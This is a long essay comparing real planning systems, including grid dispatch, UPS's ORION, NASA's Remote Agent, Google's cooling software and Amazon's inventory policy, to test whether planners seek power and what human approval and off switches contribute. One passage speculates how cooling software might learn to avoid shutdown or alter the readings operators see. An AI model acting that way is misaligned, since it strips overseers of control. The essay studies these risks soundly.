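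If demand on the same three plants is 540 MW and they have had time to reach any output level, the cheapest plan runs them at 400 MW, 130 MW and 10 MW. In ten minutes the $30 plant could add 20 MW before reaching its maximum of 150 MW, and the $35 plant could also add 20 MW, for a total reserve of 40 MW. If the operator requires 50 MW of reserve, the program moves 10 MW of production from the $30 plant to the $35 plant. This frees another 10 MW on the $30 plant, which is the faster of the two, and costs an extra $50 an hour.

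The dispatch program holds reserve only because its designers wrote in the requirement, though the result resembles a planner keeping its options open, as theorems about power-seeking predict. Zhao and colleagues report that US operators' dispatch programs are all deterministic, meaning they plan for one forecast as if it were certain. A program that plans this way and counts nothing beyond the next ten minutes gains nothing by holding reserve, so without the requirement it would hold none except by accident.

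Zhao and colleagues propose an alternative that plans for many possible futures at once. In simulations of a large real grid, it saved over 50% more than the reserve products that operators now use to cover sudden swings. Such a program would hold spare capacity because doing so served its objective, without a rule telling it to. This would still be authorized acquisition, but it would also be a real step toward the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and a grid operator would have a purely commercial reason to take it.

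### Who approves a run

At PJM, a dispatcher approves the computer's solution before new targets go to the plants. According to PJM's Vijay Shah in *EMS* (2024), the computer takes about a minute and a half to solve a case and 20 to 30 seconds to display it. The dispatcher then takes two to two and a half minutes to review it and three seconds to approve it. Sending the targets to the plants takes about another ten seconds.

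*Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Siva Josyula, 2019), from PJM's independent market monitor, reports that PJM's dispatch software solved 242,076 cases from January to May 2019 and that dispatchers approved 62,252 of them, about 26%.

The program produced more plans than dispatchers could use, so the three in four they did not approve were not necessarily rejected for being bad. Each run solved three cases with different adjustments to the demand forecast, and dispatchers would normally use no more than one of them. The program also ran about every three minutes, although the targets were five minutes apart. The five months contained about 43,500 five-minute intervals, so dispatchers approved more cases than there were intervals to fill. These counts predate November 2021, when PJM moved to a run every five minutes. Each of the newer runs has five cases (Shah 2024, in *Education*), which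 would lower the approval rate further even if dispatchers were no stricter.

Dispatchers did use their discretion when a case showed a shortage of reserves, approving only 1.2% of such cases (28 of 2,341). A shortage raises prices sharply and may appear under only one of the three forecasts. Dispatchers may have distrusted that forecast or been reluctant to trigger the high prices, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

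About 180,000 cases went unapproved in those five months. Each contained only prices, output targets, and assignments of reserves and similar services, so human reviewers could not have been blocking attempts to seek power when they left these cases unapproved. The PJM manual's reasons for not approving a case are bad input data, computer trouble, or an event on the grid such as a plant failing.

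The review is also cursory, because nobody can check thousands of values in two minutes. A dispatcher presumably looks at totals, overloaded lines and prices. The manual lists "unintentional approval" of a case among the errors that require PJM to recalculate prices.

Dispatchers are good at noticing when the model doesn't match the grid. Shah describes a solar farm that is producing 50 MW but whose operator has told PJM it can produce 100 MW. More output from the farm would relieve an overloaded line, so the program sends it a target of 100 MW and treats the overload as solved. The extra 50 MW never arrives because the sun isn't strong enough, and the line stays overloaded until a dispatcher manually calls on another plant. A year later, PJM's *Wind and Solar Dispatch in Real-Time Market Clearing Engines* (2025) still treated such mismatches as a problem to fix.

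People also act first in an emergency. When a plant fails, a dispatcher declares an event and messages the other plants to use their reserves, while the dispatch program may need 10 to 15 minutes to reflect the loss. Monitoring Analytics' *Synchronized Reserve Events* (2021) says that the last case approved before such an event doesn't adequately match the dispatchers' spoken instructions. If the program fails or dispatchers cannot use its results, they go "OFF SCED", which means they run the grid by hand with other control software. This is an ordinary procedure with its own pricing rules.

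### Texas and Australia

ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, serves more than 27 million customers with over 1,460 generating units, according to its *Real-Time Co-Optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B)* (2026). Its dispatch program also runs every five minutes, but it sends out the targets automatically. *SCED Base Point Dispatch* (2006), an ERCOT design paper written before the current market opened, recommended sending every plant's representative a target with each run and an updated one every four seconds. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) describes the resulting targets and prices as "immediately binding". Neither description includes a step where a person approves the run.

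A separate control system handles the seconds between runs. ESIG's *ERCOT Regulation Service* explains that the system raises or lowers the output of certain generators every four seconds, as needed, to hold the grid's frequency near 60 hertz. No person could review signals sent that often. ERCOT's staff can still intervene in dispatch, and its monthly operations report (ERCOT, 2026) has a regular heading for manual overrides.

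Australia's main grid operator, AEMO, also sends targets electronically wherever it can. Under the procedure in AEMO's *Dispatch* (2021), a dispatch engine selects energy and frequency services together, and the results go straight to plants or their control systems. Plant operators mostly decide for themselves when to switch on, but AEMO sends start instructions to those that bid a fixed start-up profile.

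AEMO's procedure is most detailed about plants that don't follow the engine's targets. Software flags a plant whose output strays too far from its target. In manual mode, someone at AEMO then phones to ask why. If the plant neither follows its targets nor submits a more realistic bid within two dispatch intervals, AEMO declares it "non-conforming" and adds a constraint that fixes its output at a level AEMO chooses. Breaking this constraint carries a penalty of 1,160 times the market's maximum price, so the engine will almost never produce a plan that breaks it. The constraint stays until the owner reports that the plant can follow targets again.

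When a plant doesn't follow its dispatch instructions, people and compliance software deal with it, and the engine receives corrected information about what the plant can do. The engine cannot make the plant comply. AEMO can also suspend the normal market, as it did in June 2022.

Comparing these three operators roughly tests whether human approval explains the absence of power-seeking. PJM's dispatchers approve each run, while those in Texas and Australia do not, and the programs otherwise solve very similar problems. There is no widely known case of power-seeking by any of them. Approving each plan therefore seems unnecessary for preventing it as long as the other limits hold. PJM's example does not show whether approval would be enough without those limits.

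### New inputs and new decisions

By 2024, PJM's control room was using machine learning for forecasts. Shah reports that the dispatch program takes its demand forecast from a neural network that forecasts six hours ahead and updates every five minutes. An error in that forecast changes how much power plants generate. The network doesn't choose between plans, though, and the October 2025 edition of PJM's manual still describes a linear program doing that. PJM was also adopting AI for office work. Donnie Bielak's *PJM Interconnection Queue Progress* lists software that checks for missing or faulty information in applications to connect new plants.

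The bigger recent change in Texas expanded the set of decisions the dispatch program can make. In December 2025, ERCOT began letting the program choose energy and reserves together every five minutes. Yes Energy's *ERCOT RTC+B Market Redesign FAQ* describes this as an enhancement of the existing engine. ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Protocol Revisions* (2025) lists dozens of subsections of the market rules that ERCOT revised for it. The program gained this valuable control only because people spent years adding it, and the new decisions are of the same kind as the old ones.

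### Why the first ORION failed

Long before ORION, starting in the 1970s, UPS engineers planned deliveries by drawing up a "base route" for each small area, a continuous path past every address with enough work for three to five vans. Each van took a share of the path. Loaders memorized it to decide which shelf a package went on, and drivers followed it loosely, changing it as they judged best. Holland and colleagues mention drivers who knew to avoid a school as it let out.

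The first version of ORION ignored all of this. It treated the job as a traveling salesman problem with time windows, which means finding the lowest-cost route that visits every stop once and meets every promised delivery time. Exact methods were too slow, because a driver leaves as soon as the van is full and one wasted minute per driver per day would cost UPS about $15 million a year, so ORION searches by trial instead. The team tested it by following its routes in a car.

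After several months they concluded that drivers could not use the routes. Packages were misplaced, deliveries to businesses were late, and the order of stops followed no consistent pattern from day to day. The map put some customers in the wrong place, and some of UPS's performance measures conflicted with ORION's objectives. UPS stopped the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or drop it.

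The main fault was in how the team had defined the problem, because the search already found routes that scored well on the measure it was given. Whether a route was usable depended mostly on unwritten knowledge, and even after a century of deliveries UPS had few rules defining a good route. Planners often go wrong in this way, and it involves no power-seeking.

### How UPS repaired it

The team's engineers and mathematicians disagreed for a while about what "consistent" meant. To settle it, they built routes by hand, spending months on a single route with several days of data. That led them to put the base route into the optimization. From past deliveries they worked out the earliest and latest place each customer usually had in the order, and charged the route a penalty for going outside that range. In the published formulation, ORION minimizes

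driving and service cost + waiting cost + penalty for lateness + penalty for stops too early or too late in the order.

Suppose a customer has usually been between third and tenth on the delivery route, and a new route would put her fourteenth, four places too late. If each late place costs $2 (an invented figure), the new route has to save more than $8 elsewhere to be worth it. Local planners can change the ranges, for example to keep a van close to its base route at Christmas, when the van is so full that the driver can hardly reach the packages at the back.

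UPS also added penalties for left turns and zigzagging to the objective as part of this repair, because both maneuvers raise the risk of an accident. The penalties discourage these maneuvers, whereas strict constraints would have ruled out some routes.

In October 2007 the team took UPS's vice president of industrial engineering on a demonstration ride. Halfway through, he stopped the ride to ask whether the company had spent years telling its drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it. But the first test on a whole delivery center, with about 20 drivers in York, Pennsylvania, showed no overall improvement until the team corrected the data.

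Use of ORION at UPS grew from 21 drivers in 2008 to 268 in 2011 and all 55,000 in 2016. UPS says the system cost more than $295 million to build and deploy, and expected it to save $300 million to $400 million and 100 million miles of driving a year. These are the company's own figures, although a finance group outside the project checked them.

### The people around ORION

Local planners decide how many vans to send. While workers load the vans, the planners watch ORION's estimate of each driver's working time and move packages between vans if a driver has too much to do. They can also set a safety margin, so that ORION schedules arrivals well before the deadline on roads where traffic is unpredictable.

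UPS drivers make the final decision about their routes. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* describes a 2016 ride-along in which ORION routed a van past several houses on its list because coming back later would cost less. UPS encouraged drivers to depart from ORION's order when they saw a better option, such as making an extra stop nearby when they were ahead of schedule. Holland and colleagues concede that some drivers can find better routes than ORION, partly because its data are imperfect and partly because people can consider things it cannot.

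Since then, the most important change has been the 2020 upgrade that lets ORION replan during the day. UPS told Transport Topics in 2016 that one purpose of the planned upgrade was to adjust the route after a driver had deviated from it. In that design, the deviation only updates the van's location and the list of remaining stops, much as a corrected plant limit updates the inputs to grid dispatch in Australia. UPS was also working on a program to assign packages to vans. Software would then make a second decision that people used to make, one with more influence over how long each driver works.

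### The two planners side by side

| | PJM's five-minute dispatch | ORION |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Lowest cost of energy and reserves | Lowest cost of driving, waiting, lateness and out-of-order stops |
| Action menu | Output and reserve of each running plant, and paid cuts in consumption | Order of the stops |
| Constraints | Supply equals demand; limits on lines and plants; required reserves | Every stop once; delivery windows and usual order (both soft) |
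| Horizon | About ten minutes | One working day |
| Model scope | Plants, lines, offers, forecast demand | Packages, map, travel times, usual order |
| Human loop | A dispatcher approves each run or does without it | Planners set the limits; a driver carries out the route and may change it |

PJM's program plans only ten minutes ahead, so it has almost no time to benefit from anything it might acquire. This explanation is weaker for ORION, which could benefit from more computing power within the hour, because a step-by-step search usually finds better routes if it can try more of them. UPS runs ORION on hundreds of servers, adds more for the Christmas rush, and keeps a second data center ready to take over if the first fails. People thus provide the extra resources and protection against interruption that a power-seeking planner would try to get, and ORION has no action for obtaining either.

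The fixed set of options therefore explains more about why ORION has not sought power than the short horizon does. This explanation applies equally to the grid, where new kinds of decisions are added through rule changes and software releases. Human involvement varies much more, but the safety record does not vary with it. A dispatcher at PJM approves a plan before it takes effect, a UPS driver can ignore one while driving the route, and in Texas nobody signs off on a run.

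Neither planner's model, as documented, represents the operators' power to switch the planner off. In Chen's formulation, the decisions are plant outputs, reserves and customers' consumption, and the inputs include offers, forecasts and line limits. ORION's published formulation has variables for which stop follows which, when each begins, how long the driver waits, and how late or out of order a stop is. UPS keeps the details of the algorithm secret, so this description of ORION relies on the version UPS published.

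Both models contain information about people's past choices. ORION's usual order records drivers' habits, and PJM's program starts from the last target a dispatcher approved. But neither uses this information to predict whether anyone will accept the next plan. If PJM's dispatchers run the grid by hand for an hour and no earlier target is available, the program restarts from the plants' current output, and the hour of manual control adds nothing to the cost it minimizes.

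## Planners that act without a person approving each plan

Grid dispatch in Texas runs without anyone approving its targets. Four other planners have acted without a person approving each plan: NASA's Remote Agent, which flew a space probe for 35 hours in 1999; CASPER, which ran an Earth-observing satellite for years; the software that cools Google's data centers; and Amazon's stock-ordering system. If human review is what has kept planners from seeking power, these are good places to look for power-seeking.

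All four planners operated without a person approving each plan, but people could switch them off, so these cases test only whether approval of each plan is necessary. Approval lets people see each plan before it takes effect and reject it while the planner keeps running. An off switch lets people stop the planner at any time, but someone has to notice that something is wrong, and many plans may have taken effect by then.

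### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies, including the control software Remote Agent. Controllers usually send a probe a timed list of commands that they have checked against its operating rules. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as photographing certain asteroids for navigation, and worked out the commands on board.

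*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how Remote Agent's parts worked together. A mission manager took the goals for the next period from a long-range profile. The planner searched for a schedule that met those goals and obeyed rules about how the spacecraft works, backtracking when it reached a dead end. An "executive" program turned the schedule into commands for the engine, the camera and the probe's turns, while a diagnosis program inferred from sensor data whether anything had failed. If a simple repair didn't work, the executive requested a new plan. According to JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, if a problem was too serious, the software stopped trying to fix it and waited for help from Earth.

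The mission limited Remote Agent to 32 of the probe's 128 megabytes of memory and at most 45% of its processor. A separate program carried every message between Remote Agent and the rest of the probe, and a single command from the ground, or from the probe's own fault protection, would disable Remote Agent completely. Engineers tested these safeguards with a script that made Remote Agent use too much memory, processor time and radio capacity. They were guarding against bugs, but the same test would be useful for a planner that took computing resources on purpose.

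The team had intended to begin with a 12-hour run using a plan made on the ground. An unrelated fault on the probe delayed them by a week, so they skipped this step and went straight to a two-day run with planning on board. Almost immediately, the planner's search took a path that nobody had seen in ground tests, because the probe's file of target asteroids differed from the one on the ground and the planner was solving a slightly different problem. The resulting plan was correct, but a cautious reviewer might well have held it back.

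Remote Agent then made a new plan to deal with a simulated stuck camera switch. The probe could not communicate with Earth while it photographed asteroids, so ground staff could not approve or stop a plan during that time, and only the probe's own fault protection could have intervened.

At around 7:00 on the second morning, the team realized that Remote Agent had not turned off the engine when it should have. The cause was a programming error rather than disobedience. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, so neither could continue. The error required unlucky timing and had never shown up in about 3,000 runs on the ground, according to a project member quoted by the trade journalist John McHale. Ground staff sent a few low-level commands to find out more and then stopped the experiment.

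By late afternoon the team had found the error and written a patch. The mission's managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough. The team prepared a new six-hour run overnight. The managers approved it for that Friday with the known error still in the code, since the error was unlikely to recur. This time, supporting software failed to confirm a change in the engine's state, and Remote Agent correctly halted the engine's startup. It completed the rest of its test objectives.

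Unlike a route optimizer, Remote Agent modeled its own future operation, at least in a very limited way, because its second plan included an activity for producing the third. More processor time would also have helped it, since in ground tests the planner sometimes ran out of time before it found a plan. But it had no action for claiming more of the processor, and the engineers solved the problem by choosing a scenario that avoided the hard cases. The off switch was part of separate software, and Nayak and colleagues describe no command that would have let Remote Agent interfere with it.

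### CASPER on Earth Observing-1

CASPER, another planner from JPL, ran for much longer than Remote Agent's 35 hours. It flew on Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite in low orbit. In one typical cycle, the satellite photographs Mount Etna and a program on board checks the image for fresh lava. If it finds some, the satellite sends the image to Earth. If not, the program gives CASPER a new goal of observing the next target on a priority list. CASPER then modifies the current plan to fit in all the activities the new observation requires.

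All this happened "without interaction from the ground", according to *Realtime Decision Making on EO-1 Using Onboard Science Analysis* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2004). *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) reports that the software first controlled the satellite experimentally in 2003 and became its primary operations system in November 2004. Ground controllers could still command the satellite themselves. NASA retired the satellite in 2017.

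CASPER's core came from a planning system that JPL used on the ground (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2004, *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning*). Much the same planner has worked both as a tool for mission staff and as part of a system that carried out its own plans. There is no widely known case of it seeking power in either role. However, the targets still came from a list, and each goal was a single observation, so CASPER had little use for anything beyond the satellite's camera, memory and radio.

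### Cooling Google's data centers

Google's cooling software also moved from advising people to acting directly. Starting in 2016, a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recommended settings, which operators checked and applied by hand. The operators found this took too much effort and asked whether the software could do it for them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the result.

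Every five minutes the software takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the software picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies its safety constraints. It discards any action whose effects it cannot predict with confidence. The data center's own control system then checks the chosen settings against a second set of constraints before applying them. Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the plant to conventional rules. When direct control began, energy efficiency was 12% better than before, and nine months later it was about 30% better.

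When Google removed the approval step, it also restricted the software to a narrower range of operating conditions, which it planned to widen as the technology matured. Because both changed at once, comparing the system before and after does not isolate the effect of human approval.

Gamble and Gao report no failures. A later version, called BCOOLER, has a fuller public record. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested it for three months at each of two sites, a university and a commercial building with shops and apartments. BCOOLER could choose 12 settings, such as the temperature of the water from each chiller (40 to 52°F) and the number of pumps running (one to three). Every five minutes it:

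1. generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed rules;
2. used ten neural networks to predict each combination's energy use, and its effect on 24 limits for readings such as water temperature;
3. threw out combinations that seemed likely to break a limit;
4. usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty, but 5% of the time tried a promising one it was less sure about.

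The predictions covered only the next 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues chose a fixed horizon partly because building managers find it easier to understand than a gradual discounting of the future. They left decisions with longer effects to other methods. For example, simple rules decided how many chillers to run, because chillers should not switch on and off more than once every two hours. The short horizon was thus an engineering convenience, and engineers with a better prediction model could lengthen it without thinking of this as changing a safeguard.

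An operator had to flip a switch before the building would accept BCOOLER's settings. Control returned automatically to the standard program if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much or produced no settings, and people on either side could also disable it. After a manual shutdown, only Trane, the building-systems company, could turn it back on. BCOOLER also alternated daily with the standard program to allow a fair comparison, which makes roughly 45 planned handovers to the standard program at each site over three months. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than the standard program at one site and 13% less at the other.

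The team ran into many problems. In early versions of the neural networks, the settings had no effect on predicted energy use, because the old program had rarely varied them. Some rules contradicted each other, leaving no permitted combination of settings. Sensors failed or drifted, and the team discovered some of these faults only through close monitoring or after the building's own controls had taken over from BCOOLER.

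BCOOLER learned to correct for a faulty thermometer that no engineer had told it about. The water in a shared pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, but one chiller's own thermometer read two degrees too high, so setting that chiller to 45°F produced water at 43°F. BCOOLER improved on this by setting it to 47°F, though anyone watching only that setting might have thought the software was ignoring its limit.

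Software like this could in principle also learn to avoid being switched off. If the standard program uses more energy, settings that lead to a handover will be followed by higher energy use in the data, and a planner trained on those data could learn to avoid those settings. With a 15-minute horizon the effect would be tiny, and Luo and colleagues trained BCOOLER only on data from its own time in control, which would hide most of what followed a handover. The only obvious way for BCOOLER to stay in control using its 12 settings was to keep within the limits, as the operators wanted. A planner that could also send the operators messages, or change the readings they see, might learn to stay in control in ways they would not want.

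Google's system still seems to be in use. Data Centre Magazine (2026) says it is deployed across the company's data centres worldwide, but the 40% cut in cooling energy that the article reports comes from the 2016 advisory system, so the article is weak evidence of how much the software controls today.

### Ordering stock at Amazon

Amazon's buyers, called vendor managers, used to negotiate prices and decide how much of each product to order. In 2012 the company began trying to automate this work. Textbook methods worked for perhaps 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million, many of which sold only occasionally. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, reports that buyers at first saw the software's forecasts as suggestions. In 2015 the project became "Hands off the Wheel", and senior managers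 set targets for the share of decisions to be made without human action. Some overrides needed approval from a category manager, a senior executive.

Buyers sometimes had good reasons to override the software. If a brand told Amazon about a coming advertising campaign, for example, a buyer could raise the order to meet demand the software could not predict. But the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018) reports that buyers who did this had to justify it afterward, which made them reluctant. Unlike at PJM, where a person must approve the software's plan, people at Amazon increasingly needed approval to change it. Individual buyers had lost much of their say, but the company could still replace the software whenever it wanted.

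It soon tested a replacement. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained a neural network to read a product's sales history, stock, price, cost and similar information, and output the number of units to order. The objective for each product in each week is

price × units sold − unit cost × units ordered,

where the units sold are the smaller of demand and stock. The policy maximizes the sum of these amounts over an unlimited future, with later weeks counting slightly less. If each week counted 1% less than the one before (an invented rate), profit a year away would count about 59% as much as profit today, and profit ten years away about 0.5%.

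Training runs have to stop at some point, and the designers must choose what leftover stock is worth when they do. Madeka and colleagues point out that the policy orders cautiously if leftover stock is worthless, but aggressively if it can sell the stock back to suppliers at a high price. How much a planner accumulates can therefore depend on this technical choice.

To train the network, they replayed past sales for a sample of 80,000 products and adjusted it to earn more. This works only if the policy's orders would not have changed demand, prices, costs or delivery times, as they assumed. That can't be entirely true for a company of Amazon's size, since a very large order might well affect a supplier's prices. But a policy trained this way cannot learn to exploit such effects, because prices in the replay stay the same whatever it orders. The click-maximizing recommender described earlier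 differs because it learns from real clicks.

Amazon then tried the policy on real orders. Madeka and colleagues randomly assigned 10,000 products to either the learned policy or the existing software for 26 weeks. The learned policy held about 12% less stock, plus or minus six percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue. *Deep Inventory Management* does not mention any problems during the trial. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reports three later trials, in which learned policies held 15.2% less stock in one and 11.1% and 3.3% more in the others. Ordering stock is a form of acquisition, but planning over an unlimited horizon evidently did not lead to steady hoarding.

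Under the planner's objective, customer demand limits how much stock is worth having, even though the objective has no time limit. Suppose a product costs $20, sells for $30 and has a demand of 100 units a week. Ordering 100 units earns $1,000. Ordering 150 earns nothing that week, because the order costs $3,000 and sales bring in $3,000. The extra 50 units pay off only if they sell later.

Warehouse space is another limit. In *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management*, Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues (2024) propose charging the ordering policy a price for storage and for handling deliveries. A second neural network forecasts this shadow price, which rises when space is short, so the policy orders less. They mention that a retailer expecting a shortage might build or buy more storage, but the policy's available actions don't include this. They tested the method only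 on past data.

Amazon researchers were still developing the learned approach in July 2025. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) built known features of good ordering policies into the network. The Chinese company Alibaba has publicly reported going further. According to *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), as of October 2025 a single learned policy managed restocking for every product Alibaba sells on its shopping site Tmall, which amounts to more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Alibaba's objective penalizes both running out of stock and holding unsold stock, so hoarding would score badly.

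Amazon has also begun selling other companies planning software that gives people a larger role. The product draws on Amazon's own supply-chain system, according to Tedarik Zinciri News (2026). Distribution Strategy Group's *Amazon Expands AI Supply Chain Push with Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that monitor stock, investigate problems, recommend actions and pass the most critical issues to people for review.

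### Long horizons and off switches

Of the four planners, only Amazon's learned policy has an unlimited planning horizon. Remote Agent planned for a few days at most, CASPER pursued one observation after another, and BCOOLER looked 15 minutes ahead. Amazon's trials therefore removed two suspected safeguards, the short horizon and the approval of each order, and the policy still only ordered stock. So an unlimited horizon combined with no approval of individual plans is not enough to produce power-seeking.

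This result fits the earlier off-switch example, because Amazon's policy had no action that could block a shutdown and its model did not include shutdowns. The trials are a fairly weak test of the bounded-objective explanation, because demand caps what the policy can gain from each product. A planner whose profits could keep growing with its resources would be a much stronger test.

The off switch could not have deterred these planners, because none of the published models represents it. People might have used it to stop a planner's attempt to gain power, but then some of the recorded shutdowns should look like responses to such attempts. Instead, they followed a programming error, broken limits, contradictory rules and an experiment's timetable. This is good evidence that nobody had to stop such an attempt by Remote Agent, whose engineers documented its failures in detail. The evidence is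 weaker for Google's and Amazon's planners, because the companies have mostly published results and could have chosen not to disclose an embarrassing shutdown.

People also did a great deal of work before any of these planners acted. NASA's engineers reviewed the commands that Remote Agent produced in rehearsals, Trane and the building managers spent months refining BCOOLER's rules, and Amazon tested its policy on past sales before using it for real orders. This work shaped what the planners could do, and it was possible because each planner had a short list of actions that people could examine in advance. If a planner could take open-ended actions, such as writing and running code, people could not check the possibilities beforehand in the same way, and approving each plan might matter much more.

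## Planners that are allowed to acquire resources

Remote Agent could not claim more of its probe's processor, and PJM's dispatch program cannot build a power line. Other planners can acquire power plants or servers, or obtain a higher price for electricity, as part of their assigned task. If a fixed set of actions keeps planners within their task, these planners would be expected to take more whenever it improves their score, and something else must limit how much they take.

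### Building power plants and lines

A capacity expansion model searches for the cheapest mix of power plants, storage and transmission lines to meet future demand. Many countries rely on these models to draw up long-term plans for the power sector, according to *Power System Planning*, a guide from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL).

GenX is an open-source planner whose decision variables include new capacity, plant retirements, stronger lines and how much each plant generates (*Land Use Trade-offs in Decarbonization of Electricity Generation in the American West*, 2022). It minimizes the cost of investment, fuel and operation, plus a charge for unmet demand. *Time to AC-t* (2026) applies it to Texas and Germany, starting with the existing lines but no power plants or storage, so the model has to choose an entire fleet.

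The reasoning is the same as in the small dispatch program that rented part of a line, but over a longer period. Suppose one more megawatt of line would save $30 an hour during the 2,000 hours a year when the line is full, or $60,000 a year. If building it costs $45,000 a year, including financing, the model adds it. Each addition leaves the line full for fewer hours. Once the full hours fall to 1,500, another megawatt saves only $45,000 a year and the model stops.

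Australia's grid operator AEMO publishes a plan of this kind every two years. The *2026 Integrated System Plan* (2026) starts from about 1,000 options for developing the main grid up to 2050 and narrows them to 34 before picking the cheapest. The chosen option includes almost 120 gigawatts of large wind and solar farms, about five times the current level, and adds 6,000 km of lines to a network of 44,000 km. In one of the plan's three scenarios, AEMO (2026) puts the total investment at about 106 billion Australian dollars, including about 6 billion for new transmission, which saves 30 billion in other costs.

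This planner has a horizon of more than 20 years and many assets to choose from, but it has no means of acquiring them itself. The plan does not bind governments or private network companies, and for power plants and storage it is only guidance. A company that wants to build a large line must first compare it with the alternatives. AEMO then checks that the preferred option fits its latest plan, and the energy regulator may approve the spending. The process can take several years.

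The plan still has influence, because a large line cannot proceed through approval until AEMO's plan or an equivalent state scheme lists it as ready for action. A planner that deliberately recommended too much could therefore do some damage, but an oversized plan would usually have a more ordinary cause. Cole, Murphy and Karmakar warn in *Beginner's Guide to Understanding Power System Model Results for Long-Term Resource Plans* that overestimating growth in demand leads to an overbuilt system. They also point out that a model's answer looks definite even though it depends on planners' judgments, such as when a new type of reactor will be available.

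GenX's listed costs and decisions don't include the computers that run it. AEMO's plan includes data centers, which reach almost 10% of electricity use by 2050 in the same scenario, but only as forecast demand that the grid has to serve. Jeremy Kun writes that his organization at Google maintains optimization models that automate planning for data center growth. Such a model might recommend buying machines like the ones it runs on, but it would count having more of them for its own use as a benefit only if it represented how its own computing power affects its objective.

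### Getting more computing power

Other programs at Google obtain computing power without waiting for anyone to approve a purchase. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) describe Autopilot, which sets how much memory and processor time each of the company's internal services, or "jobs", may use. Autopilot can raise or lower a job's limits and start or stop copies of the job as demand changes. When they wrote, jobs under its control accounted for over 48% of the computing resources in use at Google.

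One of Autopilot's methods tests every possible limit against the job's past usage. It penalizes a limit for each reading above it, because the job would have run short, and for each reading below it, because some of the reserve would have gone to waste. It also penalizes changing the limit.

For example, suppose that of 100 readings of a job's memory use, 80 are at 2 gigabytes, 15 at 4 and five at 8. Each reading above the limit adds 10 points to the score and each reading below it adds 1 (these weights are invented), ignoring the penalty for changes. A limit of 4 gigabytes scores 5 × 10 + 80 × 1 = 130, a limit of 8 scores 95, and a limit of 16 scores 100. Autopilot would choose 8 gigabytes, which has the lowest score, and add a small safety margin.

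Google also charges its users for the resources they reserve and gives each user a quota, a hard limit on the total resources their jobs in one cluster of machines can acquire. Autopilot sometimes reaches this quota but cannot raise it, because it sets only each job's resource limits and number of copies.

Within the quota, Autopilot's decisions can take resources from other programs and even stop them. If a job's new limit no longer fits on its machine, Google's scheduling software makes room by shutting down lower-priority tasks, according to priorities that people set.

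People reserved more unneeded memory than Autopilot did. Jobs with manual limits left at least 46% of their reserved memory unused on average, compared with 23% under Autopilot's best method. When Rzadca and colleagues followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot, the unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. Users had a familiar instrumental motive for asking for too much, since running out of memory can kill a job while a larger reserve does comparatively little harm. Autopilot over-reserved less because its objective penalized unused memory.

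Autopilot runs as a set of ordinary jobs on the computers it manages. If engineers let it size those jobs too, it would be allocating computing power to itself. But its cost function would still penalize unused memory and would not reward better decisions made with more memory.

Facebook's RAS assigns whole servers, up to a million in a region, to "reservations" that each belong to a business unit, and reconsiders the assignment about every hour (Newell, Skarlatos and colleagues, *RAS*, 2021). Its main constraint is that every reservation must still have enough capacity if any one power domain, a group of thousands of servers, fails. A service that needs 90 servers could meet this constraint with 180 servers spread evenly over two domains or 100 spread evenly over ten. RAS penalizes the largest share in any domain, so it favors spreading 100 servers over ten domains.

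RAS holds about 4% of a region's servers, as few as it can, to protect services from being cut off. Engineers and capacity planners file the requests it must satisfy. It decides only which reservation gets each existing server, so it cannot respond to a shortage by buying more.

Automatic scaling can still get out of control. Slack, the workplace messaging company, reported that its outage on January 4, 2021, began with an overloaded network at its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Slack's software added and removed servers based on how busy the processors were and how many of the web servers' worker threads were in use. As the network slowed, threads spent more time waiting, so processor use fell and the software began shutting down servers. Engineers investigating the problem lost their connections when the software shut down the servers they were logged in to.

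So many threads were then tied up waiting that the software registered heavy demand, and between 7:01 and 7:15 in the morning it tried to add 1,200 servers. The program that sets up new servers couldn't handle that many, partly because it exceeded an AWS quota, and most of the new machines never entered service. They still counted toward the maximum size Slack had set for the group, so staff had to remove them before working servers could replace them.

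Nothing suggests that the scaler was protecting itself when it disconnected the people investigating it and then acquired over a thousand servers. Two misleading signals explain both actions, and staff switched off the automatic shutdowns without any resistance. As Slack describes it, the scaler was also more like a thermostat than a planner, because it reacted to readings instead of comparing plans.

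### Bidding with and without an effect on the price

Companies that sell electricity use planners to decide what to offer the market. A "price-taker" is a seller too small to affect the price, and a "price-maker" can affect it, as *A Learning-based Optimal Market Bidding Strategy for Price-Maker Energy Storage* (2021) explains. A planner's model can treat its owner as either one, regardless of whether the owner can actually affect the price.

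Suppose a company owns a 100 MW plant that costs $20 per megawatt-hour to run, and the city needs 150 MW. Rivals offer 80 MW at $30 and plenty more at $60. Every seller receives the price of the most expensive offer the grid operator accepts. If the company offers all 100 MW, rivals supply 50 MW and the price is $30. If the company offers only 69 MW, rivals must supply 81 MW, 1 MW more than they offer at $30, so the price rises to $60.

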